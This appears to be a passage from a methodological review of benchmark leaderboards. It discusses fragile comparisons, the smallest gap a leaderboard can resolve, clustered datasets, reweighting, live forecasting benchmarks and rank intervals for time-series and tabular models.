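Oh calls a comparison fragile if it fails any one of three checks. A critic could object that this is a very weak criterion, but Oh replies that each check has a lenient threshold. Oh requires a model to win 60% of paired runs, while Bouthillier and colleagues require about 75%. Oh also argues that the checks catch different problems and that the results don't depend on the exact thresholds. When Oh lowered the required win rate to 50%, between 35% and 75% of pairs on each leaderboard were still fragile.

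The reply about the thresholds is fair, but it understates how much the checks overlap. With many datasets and differences that follow a bell curve, all three checks become thresholds on the standardised size. A win rate of 60% corresponds to a size of about 0.25, and a removal share of 20% to about 0.35. The removal check is then the strictest, and it fails most often on eight of the ten leaderboards. Using it alone would reduce fragility on MMLU only from 39% to 35%.

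The removal check is also harsher than it sounds, because it removes the datasets that favour the leader most, and a new benchmark would be unlikely to leave out exactly those. A lead can be fragile in Oh's sense and still be unlikely to come from chance. For example, a standardised size of 0.35 over 57 subjects gives t = 0.35 × √57 ≈ 2.6, or p ≈ 0.01.

On the small speech leaderboard, by contrast, more than half of the pairs pass all three checks, but only 9% differ significantly. Two equally good models tested on eight datasets would show a standardised size above 0.35 about a third of the time, so passing the checks on so few datasets is weak evidence of a real difference.

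Adding subjects didn't reduce fragility on MMLU, which was 30% with seven randomly chosen subjects and 39% with all 57. Oh concludes that larger benchmarks are not the solution, because tasks in the same benchmark are often similar. A simpler explanation is that all three quantities describe how consistent a lead is from one subject to the next, and adding subjects makes the estimate of that consistency more precise without changing the consistency itself. The standard error of the mean gap, however, shrinks as independent subjects are added. The result is therefore good evidence that many leads on MMLU are inconsistent, but not that extra subjects are useless for estimating an average.

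Oh accepts that averages help people find good models, and objects mainly to authors who call a model "state of the art" just because it has the best mean. This objection does little to weaken the argument from expected accuracy, as long as the datasets are a fair sample.

### The smallest difference a leaderboard can detect

Sikder and Pillutla asked how large a gap between models must be for a leaderboard to detect it reliably. They studied GIFT-Eval, which ranks forecasting models by their mean rank over 97 tasks. Each task combines a dataset with one sampling frequency and one forecast length. The tasks come from only 28 source datasets, and four of these supply eight tasks each.

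They define the resolution of a comparison as the smallest true difference that a 5% test would detect 80% of the time:

resolution = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) × SE

The two t values add up to about 3.0 for GIFT-Eval. The standard error treats tasks from the same source dataset as related. A leaderboard's resolution is the median over the nine pairs of adjacent entries in its top ten.

GIFT-Eval's resolution is 6.8 rank places, while neighbours in its top ten differ by a median of 0.91 places. The whole top ten spans 11 places, less than twice the resolution. The top two entries differ by 4.25 places, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to 10.9. Only one of the nine pairs of neighbours differs significantly, and none does after correcting for multiple tests.

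Detecting the median gap would take about 1,340 source datasets, 48 times as many as GIFT-Eval has. Even that is probably too few, because new datasets may vary more than the current ones do. When Sikder and Pillutla compared the same 15 models on fev-bench data that shares no source with GIFT-Eval, the relevant standard deviation was 1.25 times as large. If new datasets vary that much, a benchmark would need about 1.6 times as many datasets as the 1,340 estimated here.

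The same calculation was possible for four other benchmarks. A ratio above 1 in the table means the typical gap between neighbours is too small for the benchmark to detect reliably.

| Benchmark | Independent sources | Resolution divided by median gap | Neighbouring pairs that differ significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 28 datasets | 7.5 | 1 of 9 |
| fev-bench | 39 groups of related datasets | 3.6 | 0 of 9 |
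| Chronos Benchmark II | 19 sources | 19 | 0 of 9 |
| TIME | 39 datasets | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| BOOM, by series | 2,554 series | 0.63 | 9 of 9 |
| BOOM, by domain | 23 domains | 2.04 | 5 of 9 |

When gaps are this small, adding new models can easily change the order of existing ones if that order is based on ranks. In the top tens of four leaderboards, new models reversed the order of 43 pairs, although nobody had rerun either model in those pairs. Sikder and Pillutla recommend showing models in the same tier when the data can't separate them.

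A larger sample of datasets would not remove every source of doubt, because some choices affect all the datasets at once. For example, leaderboards do not record how much past data each model received. When the team cut the history to 512 time steps on 70 GIFT-Eval tasks, the errors of two models rose by 15% and those of a third by 6%. The top ten spans only 12% on those tasks. The intervals around the two 15% increases start near 4%, so these effects may be smaller than the top-ten span. However, no standard error calculated over datasets would include them.

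### Clusters counted as independent datasets

BOOM, a benchmark of monitoring data from computer systems, appears twice in the table because the number of significant differences depends on what counts as an independent source. The accuracies and the gaps are the same in both calculations, but all nine pairs of neighbours in the top ten differ significantly if each of the 2,554 series counts as a source, compared with only five if each of the 23 domains counts as one.

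Series from one domain tend to favour the same models, so each additional series adds less information than a series from a new domain would. If n results come in equal clusters of m, and the differences within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean difference is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

An analyst who treats all the results as independent uses only the first factor. For eight tasks from one GIFT-Eval dataset with a correlation of 0.5, the second factor is 4.5, so the tasks count as 8 / 4.5 ≈ 1.8 independent tasks. Even a weak correlation matters in large clusters. BOOM averages 111 series per domain, so a correlation of 0.05 would multiply the variance by 6.5 and the standard error by about 2.5. In the actual data, grouping the series by domain made the resolution about three times as coarse.

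Sikder and Pillutla also measured how often ignoring clusters leads to false conclusions. They simulated leaderboards with GIFT-Eval's structure and no true differences between models. A method that resampled related tasks as if they were independent found a difference in 10 to 35% of comparisons, when the rate should have been 5%. The method they used for their own results found one in 4.4 to 6.8%.

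*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows the same error on MMLU. Its data contain the answers of 15 language models to 100 questions in each of 57 subjects, with 100 wordings of the instructions, for a total of 570,000 results per model. Each model had a clearly distinct rank when every result counted as independent. When each subject counted as one unit, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth.

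Whether to count wordings or subjects depends on the question. If only the 57 subjects matter and only the instructions will change, wordings are the right unit, and Neuhof and Benjamini found that the ranking is stable across them. For a question about a new subject, the right unit is the subject. Similarly, BOOM's fine distinctions are more reliable for further monitoring data from its existing domains than for data from a new domain. Neither calculation shows how the models would compare on retail sales, which BOOM does not include.

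### Reweighting the same datasets

The overall ranking of models can be stable even when adjacent models are too close to separate. Shchur and colleagues checked whether the most common types of data had determined the ranking on fev-bench. They recalculated the win rates of 12 models twice, first giving seven domains equal total weight, then doing the same for six groups of sampling frequencies.

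| Model | All tasks equal | Domains equal | Frequencies equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 80.2% | 77.4% |
| FlowState | 73.3% | 74.5% | 74.2% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.5% | 71.8% | 69.1% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 68.8% | 70.6% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 67.5% | 67.3% | 64.1% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 67.0% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| TFT | 51.4% | 48.7% | 45.5% |
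| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 47.6% | 52.7% |
| CatBoost | 34.4% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| Seasonal naive | 19.7% | 19.8% | 19.4% |

The top four models keep their ranks under every weighting. If domains are weighted equally, one pair of neighbouring models, Moirai-2.0 and Chronos-Bolt, swaps places. If frequencies are weighted equally, that pair and two other pairs swap. The first eight models in the table, all pretrained, stay ahead of the other four, which include boosted trees and statistical methods.

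This fits the results on resolution. Sikder and Pillutla put the resolution of a later version of fev-bench, with more models, at 7.5 points of win rate. All the pairs of models that swapped places were less than 6 points apart. The lowest-ranked of the eight pretrained models is more than 15 points ahead of the next model, so a change in the mix of datasets is much less likely to reverse their order.

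Shchur and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by resampling the tasks. Chronos-2's lead was significant, but they could not separate TiRex from TimesFM-2.5 and say that either could come second on a different mix of tasks. Both checks reuse the same 100 results, so they show what would happen with more energy data or less retail data, but not with kinds of data that the benchmark lacks.

### New weeks and new kinds of task

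A benchmark's datasets also come from particular periods. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasting models on events that have not happened yet, such as next week's air quality or river levels, and scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Ten of its 17 datasets supplied data reliably enough for the first results.

Over four consecutive weeks, the lead passed among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. The ranking used CRPS, which measures how well a model's whole range of predictions fits the outcome. Wen and colleagues conclude that no single model always dominates. With only ten datasets, though, the lead could easily change by chance even if the models' true order stayed the same.

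Wen and colleagues also compare the live results from June with three fixed benchmarks: GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME. Chronos-2 ranks first on all three benchmarks, with TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 close behind. In the live results, these three models took the last three places among the eight pretrained models by CRPS, while Moirai-2.0 came first. They see this as evidence that fixed benchmarks fail to show how well models cope with changing conditions. Some of the fixed benchmarks also share data, which makes their agreement less impressive.

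The June reversal also calls for caution. TimesFM-2.5 had the best mean rank for its single best guesses but a worse CRPS rank than ARIMA, a classical statistical method. The benchmark treats a model that supplies only a single guess as certain, which the CRPS penalises heavily. If it scored some models this way in June, the reversal would partly reflect how the team ran them. The same three models then alternated in first place in the weekly results, which also suggests that their low June ranks were not a lasting weakness.

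Changing the kind of task can reverse a ranking more convincingly. In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on two benchmarks that pair numbers with text. TimesFM-2.5 used only the numbers, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash used both, and a combined method had Gemini write code to revise TimesFM's forecasts. On a benchmark with artificial, very specific texts, the combined method was best and TimesFM worst. On real series with real news and background information, TimesFM beat Gemini and the combined method came last. The artificial texts come close to giving instructions for changing the forecast, which suits a language model that writes code. Adding more tasks of that kind would have made the average more precise, but it still would not have represented accuracy on real series with real text.

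### Predicting a model's place on a new task

A user with a new dataset may want to know what place a model is likely to take on it. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, calculate a range for this in four steps:

1. On each dataset, test every pair of models on their cross-validation results, with a correction for the number of tests.
2. Convert the tests into a range of places for each model. If three of ten models are significantly better than a model and four are significantly worse, its place is between fourth and sixth.
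3. Collect one model's ranges from all N datasets, and sort the best places and the worst places separately, from low to high.
4. Take the best place at position (N + 1)α/2, rounded down, and the worst place at position (N + 1)(1 − α/2), rounded up. Here α is the share of datasets that may fall outside the range.

With TabArena's 51 datasets and α = 0.5, these are the 13th and 39th positions. The ranges on single datasets can also be wrong 5% of the time, so the final range is guaranteed to include the model's true place on a new dataset at least 45% of the time on average. This guarantee is cautious, since ranges calculated with α = 0.5 were right 73 to 99% of the time in simulations without tied models. A smaller α gives a stronger guarantee but a wider range.

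Rank ranges stay wide however large the benchmark is, because results vary between datasets, whereas a confidence interval for an average keeps narrowing. The earlier prediction interval for gradient boosting and the multinomial logit stays wide for the same reason, but unlike that interval, rank ranges do not assume a bell curve. In one simulation with ten models, increasing the number of datasets from 20 to 60 reduced the average width of the rank ranges only from 46% to 45% of the full range of places.

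On TabArena, RealMLP and CatBoost have identical prediction ranges for different reasons. RealMLP's place is often known precisely on an individual dataset, especially when the task is to predict a number, but it varies between datasets. CatBoost's place is uncertain on most datasets. Someone who needs to predict a number can learn more from the ranges on datasets with that task than from the overall range.

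Neuhof and Benjamini's guarantee requires the new dataset to come from the same population as the old ones, so it can't make up for a poor choice of datasets. A user can make this assumption more plausible by keeping only datasets that resemble the new one. In one such analysis, Neuhof and Benjamini kept TabArena's 13 regression datasets and compared only tree-based models. CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost consistently outperformed the others, with little difference between their tuned and ensembled versions. The guarantee still holds if the user selects datasets based on knowledge of the subject, but a user who selects them by looking at the models' results has to set some data aside for the final calculation.
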